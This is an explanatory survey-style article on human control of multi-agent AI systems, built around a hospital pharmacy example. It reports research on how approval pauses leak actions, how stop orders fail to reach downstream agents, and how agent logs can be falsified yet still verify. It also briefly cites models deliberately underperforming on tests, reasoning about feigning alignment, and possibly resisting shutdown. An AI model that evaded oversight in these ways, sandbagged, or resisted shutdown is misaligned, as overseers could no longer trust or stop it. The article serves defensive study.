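A setting's name can also suggest more restraint than the setting provides. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts how the main agent edits files, but a single agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, none of which required the user's consent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode prevents the agent from running commands, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

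Codex's two approval modes have identical authority separation scores but differ in how much control they give humans. The second participant is the user in "Ask for approval" and an AI reviewer called Guardian in "Approve for me", so the number of outcomes that need a human's consent falls from 279 in the first mode to zero in the second. Guardian can also bring about 134 of the outcomes alone, most of them reads of protected information.

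Chen and colleagues measured what is possible in particular versions of the products, not how often it happens or how much harm it would do. Reading a protected file counts the same as deploying an application. The coalition sizes they report are upper limits, because an outcome may need fewer participants if they missed a way of reaching it. They count a reviewer as a full participant however carelessly it reviews, and they note that people accept most requests for permission.

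### More agents, same power

Chen and colleagues also score each participant. An outcome that a participant can bring about alone counts as 1, and an outcome that takes one partner counts as ½. The main agent in Codex's "Ask for approval" mode therefore scores

$$\frac{318 + 279/2}{599} = 0.764$$

and the user scores 0.233. When the main agent creates helpers, each helper inherits its permissions and scores 0.764 as well, while the main agent's score stays where it was. The helpers have duplicated its power. A reviewer whose approval is necessary has the opposite effect. With Gemini CLI in Yolo mode, which asks the user for almost nothing, the main agent's score fell from 0.916 to 0.468 once an AI reviewer had to approve its actions.

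Suppose the pharmacy's council can also act, and the outcome in question is that the stock system clears the suspect batch for use. If each of the five members has a login that the stock system accepts, the minimal sufficient coalitions are

$$\{1\},\ \{2\},\ \{3\},\ \{4\},\ \{5\}$$

The members may have instructions to vote first, but the stock system doesn't check for a vote, so one mistaken agent can clear the batch. Adding a sixth agent with the same login slightly increases this risk, because that agent could also clear the batch without the director.

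Suppose the stock system accepts the order only from the chair and only with the director's approval. The only coalition that can clear the batch is then {chair, director}, so nobody can clear it against her will. If the hospital later finds her too slow and gives her approval step to a "safety officer" agent, the coalition becomes {chair, safety officer}. It still has two members, and the hospital can still truthfully report that every clearance needs a second approval, but the director has lost her veto. Her formal authority may be the same in all three designs.

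The director can block an outcome only if she belongs to every coalition that could bring it about. Overruling the council may also require her to bring about an outcome it advised against. Suppose the council advises against recalling a batch, and she can only press "approve" or "reject" under its verdict. If she presses "reject", the batch stays on the wards. To get it back, she must be able to order a recall, alone or with people who will follow her instructions.

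### Consent before an action, veto during it

A person who approves actions gives consent before they start, while a person who watches a running system can only veto actions along the way. If the person says nothing, an action doesn't start under a consent rule but goes ahead under a veto rule.

A veto therefore puts the person in a race. She has to notice the problem, decide, and get the stop order to the right place before the action takes effect:

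$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

In Zhan and colleagues' smart home, the next wrong lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, and a stop order to the busiest part of the system could take 2.3 seconds to arrive. That would have left a human supervisor about five seconds to read the alarm and decide what to do. A consent rule removes this time limit, because the action waits until the person decides.

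Waiting for consent can also do harm, and the harm depends on which action needs consent. If the council needs the director's consent to order a recall, a possibly weak drug stays on the wards until she replies. If it needs her consent to keep using the batch, patients miss doses tonight if she doesn't reply. Before choosing a rule, the hospital should decide which outcome it would prefer when nobody answers. It should also check the software for time limits. If a request counts as approved after an hour without a reply, the rule gives the director only a veto, even if the software labels it as consent.

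Consent works only if the software really waits, and Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that common frameworks often don't. Khan starts from what a person would reasonably expect:

- While a request for approval is open, none of the run's actions that are supposed to wait take effect, however long the decision takes.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
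- Once the software reports that a run has stopped, nothing further from that run takes effect.

Khan tested these expectations on six frameworks with small programs that needed no AI model, so any failure came from the framework itself. Five of the six can ask for approval before an action, and all five failed the same way. If an agent started two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the framework held that one and carried out the other. An agent in the pharmacy might request approval to clear the batch and, in the same step, email the wards that the drug is safe. The email would go out while the director was still reading the request, and rejecting it wouldn't bring the email back. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

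In Khan's tests of LangGraph, pausing for a person's approval held back later steps but not other actions in the same step as the request. Across 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. Once the person approved, LangGraph also reran actions that came before the request within the same step, so an agent that reserves replacement vials and then asks for permission to buy them could reserve them twice.

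It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When AI models ran in unmodified frameworks on tasks Khan had written to make such parallel actions possible, 215 of 1,200 runs carried out an action during the pause. On a more natural set of retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. Khan's remedy is to send outside actions through a separate program, which holds them until the person decides. The program blocked every failure the tests had found. It can hold only the actions sent through it, so a hospital would have to connect the email system as well as the stock system.

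### Following a stop order down the chain

Suppose the chair asks a purchasing agent to replace the suspect batch. The purchasing agent reserves 400 vials with the supplier and puts an order in the supplier's queue, where the supplier's agent will pick it up. Ten minutes later the director hears that the backup thermometer showed normal temperatures. She no longer needs the vials, so she presses "stop".

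A stop order can fail on its way to the next agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, a cancellation may arrive after the work is complete, and the receiver may ignore it if the request "cannot be cancelled". Under A2A, a standard for communication between agents, each cancellation covers a single task, as Zhan and colleagues found when they compared the controls of such systems. If the chair has split the work into eight tasks, someone has to find and cancel all eight.

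A cancellation that seems to succeed may not stop the work. In all six frameworks that Khan tested, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the cancellation, typically because the tool was running in a part of the program that the cancellation didn't reach.

The director might see the purchasing agent confirm the cancellation, its program exit, and the hospital withdraw the agent's login. But if the supplier's queue has already accepted the order, the supplier's agent could still read it half an hour later and turn the reservation into a purchase. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to show that a sign can be true without proving that the work has stopped. The confirmation shows only that one agent received or attempted the cancellation. The program may have handed on work before it exited,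 and withdrawing the login doesn't affect an order that the supplier accepted earlier.

When asked, every system can correctly answer that it has finished while an order is still on its way. The hospital's system may correctly report that it has nothing left to send, just before it sends a last message. The supplier's system may correctly report that nothing has come in, just before that message arrives.

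Zhu and Wang propose a stop in several steps. The hospital first cancels the permission under which the work began, so that no agent can start new tasks under it. Each outside system that could still carry out an action, such as the supplier's order desk, then blocks anything that depends on the old permission. Finally, the hospital matches every message one system sent with a message another received, and accounts for any order that went through before the block was in place. The supplier's agent can keep serving other hospitals, since their orders rest on other permissions.

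In small tests with simulated suppliers, a scheduled action still went through in both runs after a cancellation alone, and also after the permission was cancelled without a barrier. With the barrier in place, the system refused the late action, even after a restart. The method's weakness is that the supplier must cooperate. A supplier whose system offers neither a barrier nor a reliable way to check an order's status can't help prove that the work has stopped.

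For this reason, Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether the work has stopped: yes, no, and "indeterminate". Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, however much time has passed. This rule would be useful for the director's screen. If the screen shows "stopped" as soon as the chair confirms, she will go home, but if it shows "unknown: no answer from the supplier", she will phone to check. Even a proven stop applies only to future actions. If the supplier has already shipped the vials, the director has to return them or pay for them.

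### Which actions should wait for a person?

Because a late stop order is so unreliable, it makes sense to use staged commitment, which means putting the steps nobody can reverse last and asking for consent just before them. If the council thinks a batch is bad, it could first lock the remaining vials in the store, which a pharmacist can reverse in a minute. It could then reserve replacements, with free cancellation until the next morning. After both steps, it would ask the director for permission to destroy the batch. A right of veto is enough for the earlier steps because they are easy to undo, but destroying the vials needs her consent.

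The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends something similar. Its companion report on AI agents says that people can't approve every action in a long series, so it recommends requiring human decisions at fixed points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. These checks should be relaxed only for agents that have proved reliable. The report cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that the user has set.

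The report recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions during a run. The more serious the problem, the stronger the response can be, from slowing the agent down, to cutting off its access to sensitive systems, to shutting it off completely. Actions that belong together should be reversible together, so that cancelling the replacement vials also cancels the courier. The stop control should be outside the agent, because a sufficiently capable agent might resist a shutdown that conflicts with its goals.

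Liu and Xu sort tasks by risk alone. In their scheme, AI may decide routine matters such as data entry, people supervise its proposals on moderately risky tasks, and people make the final decision on high-risk ones such as surgery. Reversibility is a useful second criterion because it also depends on timing. A person can easily cancel the order for replacement vials in the afternoon but can't cancel it after delivery, although its risk level hasn't changed. A checkpoint should therefore come before the action becomes irreversible, which may be hours after the council proposed it.

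Expert advice and a survey of what companies do support these practices, but neither shows that such checkpoints catch more errors. The Singapore report describes the practices as uneven in maturity, especially for systems with many agents. It also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted the agent more often. This shift from consent towards veto spares users approval fatigue but makes them depend on stop orders arriving in time.

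Somebody also has to decide which actions count as risky or irreversible. If the chair labels its own proposals, the council decides when it needs permission, and a mistake about the drug can also lead it not to ask. It is safer for the hospital to write the list of irreversible actions into the stock system, where the agents can't edit it.

Even a good list can miss the decision that matters most here. "No recall" is a recommendation to do nothing, so it triggers no checkpoint for irreversible actions, yet each dose that a patient receives from a weak batch is irreversible. The hospital could lock a batch automatically as soon as two wards report a problem with it. Someone would then have to unlock the batch to keep it in use, and the stock system could require the director's consent. Some patients would have to wait for a drug that has nothing wrong with it on evenings when she is hard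 to reach, so the hospital might reserve the rule for drugs that it can replace within a few hours.

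## How can each agent's contribution be recorded and measured?

The pharmacy director has to find out which agent misread a certificate before she can drop that agent, and the chair's text may not name it. The trace, which holds every message and tool call of the run, should contain the answer, but *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as long, free-form and often messy text not designed for people to read. She therefore needs a record she can read in minutes, with the trace available to anyone who has to check the details.

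### What a usable record holds

| Entry | Example from the pharmacy | What the director can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each member | Member 5, its model and version, its full instructions, its tools | Whether several votes came from one model |
| First answer | "Recall", written before member 5 saw any other answer | Whether members agreed before they talked or only afterwards |
| Evidence | The temperature log, with the lines that show the gap | Whether the claim has a basis |
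| Changes of position | Member 3 moves from "recall" to "no recall" after reading member 1's answer, and gives a reason | Who persuaded whom, and with what |
| The chair's edits | The gap becomes "a minor documentation issue" | Whether the chair kept, altered or dropped a point |
| The principal's decision | Approval at 17:50 of one exact text | What she had in front of her when she decided |

Each member's first answer is the easiest entry to lose, because a system that saves only the last round of a debate overwrites it. Asking the member again later won't recover it, since the member has by then read the others' answers. The record should also include missing answers, because a crashed member could otherwise look like one with no objection. In Liu's Meta Council, where members never see each other's work, the software gives the chair a list of every member that failed to return a valid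 report.

### From a sentence back to a member

The chair's edits are the hardest entry to fill in, because the chair writes new sentences instead of copying old ones. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed a method for summaries of several news articles, and a council could use it with the members' answers in place of the articles. It has five steps:

1. A language model breaks each answer into single claims and copies out, word for word, the passage behind each claim. An ordinary program then searches the answer for that passage and stores its position. If it can't find the passage, it discards the claim.
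2. The system groups claims that mean the same thing, after checking that each one implies the other. It also flags claims that contradict each other.
3. It selects the groups that will go into the final text.
4. The chair writes from the numbered groups and must end every sentence with the numbers it used.
5. Another model checks that the cited passages support every part of each sentence. The system tries to repair a sentence that fails, and deletes it if the repair fails too.

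The numbers point to stored passages, so every sentence in the final text leads to a real passage in some member's answer, however badly the models perform. But the passage may not support the sentence, for instance because the first model misread it or the system grouped two claims that differ. Software that compares wording rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as very similar. Without the two-way check in step 2, the precision of the grouping fell from 90% to 71%. In Guan's tests on news articles, people needed less than a third of the usual time to verify a claim.

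Step 3 needs a change before a council can use it. Guan's system favours claims that appear in several sources, which is sensible for news but would count against a finding that only one member noticed, such as a gap in a log. The numbers do make omissions easy to find, because a program can list every group that no sentence cites. If the gap is on that list, the director knows the chair left it out.

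Claims also change when agents pass them on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through five agents, each of which had to write a concise summary for the next. When the same small open model did all five steps, 75% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent and 63% after the fifth. When a different model did each step, only 31% kept their meaning after the fifth.

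Cao and Dou then had the agents pass on a form with separate fields for the claim, its support status, its source, its evidence and its history. When all the agents used the same model, 98% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent and 97% after the fifth. Because the form replaced the free summary, the test can't show how much of the effect came from knowing the source and how much from having a fixed field for the claim. Either explanation is a reason to have members send the chair a filled-in form instead of an essay. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls reliable tracing of claims an open problem in longer runs, where agents paraphrase, compress and reuse each other's material many times.

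### Identifiers, signatures and the person who keeps the log

A model's name doesn't identify a council member, because two members may run on the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes partial identifiers, meaning that they narrow down the possible agents without singling one out. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an agent ID that combines a unique identifier with the names of those who created, deployed and control the agent, its software version, its creation and expiry dates, and a hash of the model's parameters (a short fingerprint that changes if the parameters change). A hospital that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the parameters, so it can only log the version that the vendor reports.

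The ID also comes with a signing key. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines signing as attaching a mark that only the key's holder can produce but anyone can verify. A signature on the fifth member's report ties the report to that member's key. It doesn't prove that the log has a gap, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that someone could steal an ID.

To make later changes visible, the logging software can link the entries in a hash chain. The fingerprint of each entry covers both the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

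$$h_k = H(\text{entry}_k,\ h_{k-1})$$

If someone later changes the fifth member's answer from "recall" to "no recall", the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain can see the break. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with a chain that also used a secret key. The attempts included edits, deletions and swapped entries.

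A person who controls the whole log can still rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it. They can also remove the last entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, wherever it is cut. The remedy is to regularly give an outsider, such as the hospital's auditor, a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

None of this helps if an entry was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 frameworks that run an agent, pass on its tool calls and write the log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then made one program falsify its own log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence, and the program's hash chain verified every time. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely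 used coding agent, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models whether each log was genuine. A majority of the human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. The AI model that best distinguished between the two flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones.

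A second record, kept by software outside the agent's control, worked much better. The software logged all traffic between the agent's program and the model, along with the processes the program started. In a test whose rules Dai and colleagues had fixed beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched ones. The test covered coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, not councils. But the arrangement would suit the hospital, whose IT department could route all messages between the members, the chair and the model vendors through its own gateway.

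The director's approval also needs an independent record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. One email went out after a click in the agent's own chat window, but the firm's separate authorisation server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. Under the firm's policy, the click doesn't count as approval. The pharmacy should likewise record the director's approval in a log that the council can't write to, with a hash of the text she saw. If the chair revises the text at 17:55, nobody can pass off the director's 17:50 approval as approval of the new version. Even so, as Zhao notes, no log shows what the approver understood.

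### Hiding names from the members but not from the principal

Karpathy's llm-council removes the models' names before the members rank each other's answers. One reason to hide the names is that models used as judges tend to favour their own output, a known bias listed by Liu. Another is to limit deference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in rank can keep junior crew from speaking up. It suggests that an AI agent may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to agree with whoever addresses them. A member that doesn't know an objection comes from a smaller model can't dismiss it for that reason.

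The director needs the names because she may want to know how often a member has been right, whether four votes came from a single model, or whose permissions to withdraw. The software can hide the names from the agents and still give them to the director if it assigns the members random letters, draws new ones for each session, and stores the key where no agent can read it. A model might still recognise its own style. Liu's chair sees each member's name, role and model next to its report, so it could favour some members in the synthesis. The software could withhold the model names from the chair and restore them in the director's copy.

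### What is one vote worth?

Once the record shows who voted for what, we can try to calculate each member's share in the result. Suppose "no recall" needs three of the five votes. The simplest measure, the single switch, gives a member a score of 1 if changing only that member's vote would change the result, and 0 if it wouldn't.

In the pharmacy, the vote was four to one against a recall. If one of the four switches, the vote is three to two, and if the dissenter switches, it is five to zero. Neither switch changes the result, so every member scores zero, as though nobody had contributed to it.

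The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by looking at all possible groups of members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ members and $v(S)$ the value that a group $S$ achieves without the others. Here $v(S)$ is 1 if the group contains at least three votes for "no recall", and 0 otherwise. The share of member $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

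The square brackets hold what member $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the members line up in random order. The formula therefore gives the average of what $i$ adds when it joins the members ahead of it.

Each of the four majority members changes the outcome only when it casts the third vote for "no recall", which happens when it comes third among the four. That is the case in a quarter of all orders, so each gets ¼. The dissenter gets nothing because it never adds a vote for "no recall".

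With a vote of three to two, each of the three majority members could have changed the result alone:

| Vote for "no recall" | Single switch, each majority member | Shapley value, each majority member | Each dissenter, on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 |

The single switch is useful for judging how close the decision was, since it shows whether one mistaken member could have changed it. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit, because the shares always add up to the value of the whole group.

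Both measures can badly misjudge the dissenter. Suppose the director reads the fifth member's objection, can't reach the storeroom, and orders the recall. The votes haven't changed, so the dissenter still scores zero, even though its finding led the director to order the recall.

The error is in $v$, which counts votes for a recommendation that the director rejected. To measure influence on her decision, we can set $v(S)$ to 1 if the members of $S$ can get news of the gap to her, and 0 otherwise. This requires both the fifth member, who found the gap, and the chair, who passed it on, so each gets ½ and the four majority members get nothing. We can't tell from the votes alone which $v$ is right, so the record must also include the director's decision and the point that persuaded her.

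### What the calculation costs with real agents

For written answers there are no votes to count, so researchers let $v(S)$ be the quality of the answer produced by a team $S$ drawn from the agents. They have to run and score every possible team, which means 7 teams for three agents, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared ways of measuring contribution on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked separately. The full Shapley calculation took 95.9 model calls per question. Leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time and measures how far the score drops, took 54.8 calls. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper's own method runs the team only once. A language model traces which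 agent's material supports each point that earned marks, and a formula converts those links into Shapley shares. This took 13.7 calls and reached a correlation of 0.814.

Leave-one-out did better in other systems. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested teams of four to six agents on planning, office work, web research and programming. Correlations between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings averaged 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed an agent, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for). The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. As in the four-to-one vote, removing either one changed little, because the other did its work.

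A shortcut that takes even less computation is to ask a model what would have happened without a given agent. On the planning tasks, Lu and colleagues found that these guesses were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. So the director shouldn't rely on the chair's opinion about which members were unnecessary.

An agent's score also depends on which result the evaluator measures. Lu and colleagues swapped the model behind one agent at a time in a team of medical agents. Changing the Specialist agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's medical ethics score more than any other swap. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and left accuracy steady, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. A hospital that measures only accuracy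 and drops the lowest-scoring agent could therefore make the team worse on medical ethics without noticing.

### Where attribution breaks down

If all the members run on one model, their separate scores may mean little. Liu tested a panel on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and the members gave the same answer to 19 of 20 questions whatever profession they were assigned. The Shapley value would divide the credit for a unanimous vote into five equal shares, even though there was in effect one opinion. If the record includes model versions, the hospital can treat all members on one model as a single participant. If the four majority members share a model and the dissenter has another, the first model gets all the credit for "no recall" and the second gets none.

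Copying distorts the shares in another way. Suppose member 3 reads member 5's report during a debate and repeats the point about the gap. If we look only at the final round, either member could have got the point to the director, provided that the chair passed it on, so the Shapley value gives the chair ⅔ and the two members ⅙ each. But member 3 would have had nothing to repeat without member 5, so the fair division is still ½ for member 5 and ½ for the chair. Jiang and colleagues' method gives no credit for such redundant rewording, but it can do so only if the record shows who raised the point first.

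A chair that merges members' answers can write statements that no member made. *MAVEN* (2026) includes the instructions for such an agent, which must merge several drafts into one "consensus draft" and, where they contradict each other, either state the contradiction or pick the side with stronger evidence. If four members answer "no recall" and one answers "recall", a chair might write "keep the batch in use, but check the log within 24 hours". That may be good advice, but no member gave it, so the record should list it as the chair's own. The chair can also have more influence on the result than its share of the content suggests. When Jiang and colleagues planted errors in one agent's output at a time, some agents that had contributed little could still ruin the final result.

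The reasons members state are the least reliable part of the record. The fifth member may name the gap in the log as its reason for recommending a recall, even though its instructions to be cautious would have led it to recommend one anyway. A signed and complete log would show that the member gave this reason, but not that the reason was true. Tomašev and colleagues think that most AI agents today arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests or reasoned about pretending to share their developers' aims.

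The hospital can test a stated reason by taking it away. Jiang and colleagues give one possible criterion: a piece of evidence $P$ supports a statement $s$ if the member becomes clearly less likely to make the statement once $P$ is missing from its input $x$, so that

$$p(s \mid x) - p(s \mid x \setminus P) \ge \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest drop that counts. The pharmacy could run the fifth member 20 times on the original files and 20 times with ordinary readings in place of the gap. If it recommends a recall 18 times with the gap and 17 times without it, the gap was probably not what moved it. If the numbers are 18 and 2, the gap mattered, though the rest of the explanation could still be wrong.

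The director rarely has time for 40 extra runs before the evening medication round. She doesn't need them to decide about the batch, because the log has a gap regardless of why the member mentioned it, and she can find out from the storeroom how warm the drug got. The test is more useful afterwards, when the hospital decides whether to trust that member's explanations in other cases.

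## Can anyone tell which agent caused a failure?

On the most widely used test, the best methods identify the same agent as human experts in about two-thirds of failed runs, but the same step in fewer than half. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the one mistake that caused a run to fail.

### The decisive error

Suppose the pharmacy's council advises against recalling another batch, and a week later a laboratory finds that the drug has lost much of its strength. The trace has five steps:

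| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chair | Asks the members whether the batch ever got too warm |
| 2 | Member 2 | Reads the supplier's certificate and reports a limit of 25 °C, which belongs to another product on the same page (the correct limit is 8 °C) |
| 3 | Member 3 | Finds a peak of 14 °C in the temperature log and reports that this is below the limit |
| 4 | Member 4 | Has the job of checking figures against the original documents, but confirms the result without opening the certificate |
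| 5 | Chair | Writes "No recall. The drug never got too warm." |

The false sentence that the director reads comes from step 5, but the problem began unnoticed in step 2. Member 3 compared the two numbers correctly, and only the limit it used was wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $\tau$ be the trace, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace what agent $i$ did at step $t$ with a correct action, let the rest of the run follow from it, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success. Several mistakes may pass the test, so the definition collects them in a set $C(\tau)$ and takes the earliest:

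$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) \mid Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\}, \qquad (i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

If member 2 had reported 8 °C, member 3 would have found the peak too high and the chair would have recommended a recall. The run would also have succeeded if member 4 had opened the certificate, or if the chair had done so before writing. So $C(\tau)$ contains steps 2, 4 and 5, and the decisive error is member 2's misreading.

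### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues also built the first large collection of such failures, Who&When, with 184 logs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each a team of agents for a single question. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. These logs average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the rest.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each log. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed. The labels are therefore the experts' consensus about what would have happened, which nobody checked by rerunning the systems.

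The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first decisive mistake it saw, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), and going step by step was best for naming the step (14.2%). Picking a step at random would have been right 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way, so going step by step was barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

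### What the inputs add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it had received. In the pharmacy, such a log would include member 2's report of a 25 °C limit but not the certificate with the correct limit, so the report would look correct. It would also omit member 4's instructions, so a reader couldn't know that member 4 was supposed to check the certificate.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, this time with every input, instruction and setting. A GPT-4o agent that could look up any step identified the right agent in 66% of these runs and the right step in 30%. With only the outputs, it identified the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%.

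Their definition of the decisive step is also stricter. It is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. In the pharmacy run, this makes member 4 the culprit instead of member 2, although the trace is the same.

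Even "inevitable" needs interpretation. Chen and colleagues define it to mean that every feasible continuation fails. Read literally, that might make nothing inevitable before step 5, because the chair could always have happened to open the certificate. Their annotators had to judge what each agent could reasonably be expected to catch. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

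### Tracing how an error spreads

Newer methods try to follow an error through the run instead of judging each step alone. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) draws a graph of the run. A language model first lists suspicious steps. It then draws an arrow from one step to a later one if the earlier step was both necessary for the later one and enough to cause it. Finally, it compares hypothetical corrected versions of the run and picks the step whose correction brings the answer closest to the right one.

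*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that starts from the wrong final answer. It works backwards through the information that went into the answer, then forwards, noting where an error enters, passes on unchanged, changes form or gets corrected. In the pharmacy, it would trace "never got too warm" back to the comparison of 14 °C with 25 °C, and then to the certificate. The method also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. It leaves at most four suspects, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

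The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues gave their method the right answer to each question, and it identified at best 53.2% of steps correctly on the short logs and 24.1% on the long ones, with different models. Liao and colleagues withheld the answer, and their method scored 50.0% and 32.8% with GPT-4o.

A fairer comparison came in November from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, who reran ten earlier methods on all 184 logs with the same models and gave each the right answers. These are some of their results with the model GLM-5.3-Flash:

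| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 61.4% | 9.8% | 8,200 |
| Step by step | 47.3% | 30.4% | 32,000 |
| Repeated halving | 51.6% | 28.3% | 15,300 |
| A2P (whole log, guided reasoning) | 62.0% | 40.8% | 8,400 |
| DCFA (dependency graph) | 58.7% | 36.4% | 141,200 |
| CoLFA | 66.3% | 46.7% | 7,100 |

Like the simplest method, A2P gives the model the whole log in one call, but it adds instructions that lead the model through the causes. Those instructions alone raised step accuracy by 31 percentage points. The dependency graph, a more elaborate method, did worse than A2P and used about 17 times as many tokens.

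CoLFA, which Luo and colleagues developed, uses ordinary rules to select the steps that led to the final result. The rules follow handoffs between agents, and numbers or names that recur in later steps. The model receives only the selected steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest. Researchers who rerun their rivals' methods may not get the best results from them, so CoLFA's lead is less certain than the table suggests. The comparison didn't include Liao and colleagues' method, whose published results average about 45% when weighted by the number of logs.

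Better models have helped as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, given plain prompts, named the right agent in 82% of the long logs in Who&When and the right step in 36%. In 2025, GPT-4o's best result on the long logs was 57% and 12%, when it read the whole log to pick an agent and then checked that agent's steps one by one. The new percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test used only 28 of the 58 long logs. If so, one more correct answer would add almost four points.

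Failures in long runs are still very hard to trace. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 23.6% of them, and came within five steps in 36.2%.

### Changing a step and running it again

All these methods involve reading a finished log and reasoning about what would have happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that reading alone can't separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to use replay, which means restoring the system to an earlier point, changing one thing, and letting it run on.

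For the pharmacy, the hospital would return the council to the start of step 2, enter the correct limit of 8 °C, and let the same agents continue. It would have to use a copy of the stock system and switch off email, or a test of last week's failure could trigger a real recall.

One successful rerun proves little, because the agents might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They collected 62 failed runs of agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one step to change and one replacement action. The shop's agent then continued five times from the new action $a'$ and five times from its own original action $a_t$. With $Y_j = 1$ for a continuation that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the score is

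$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

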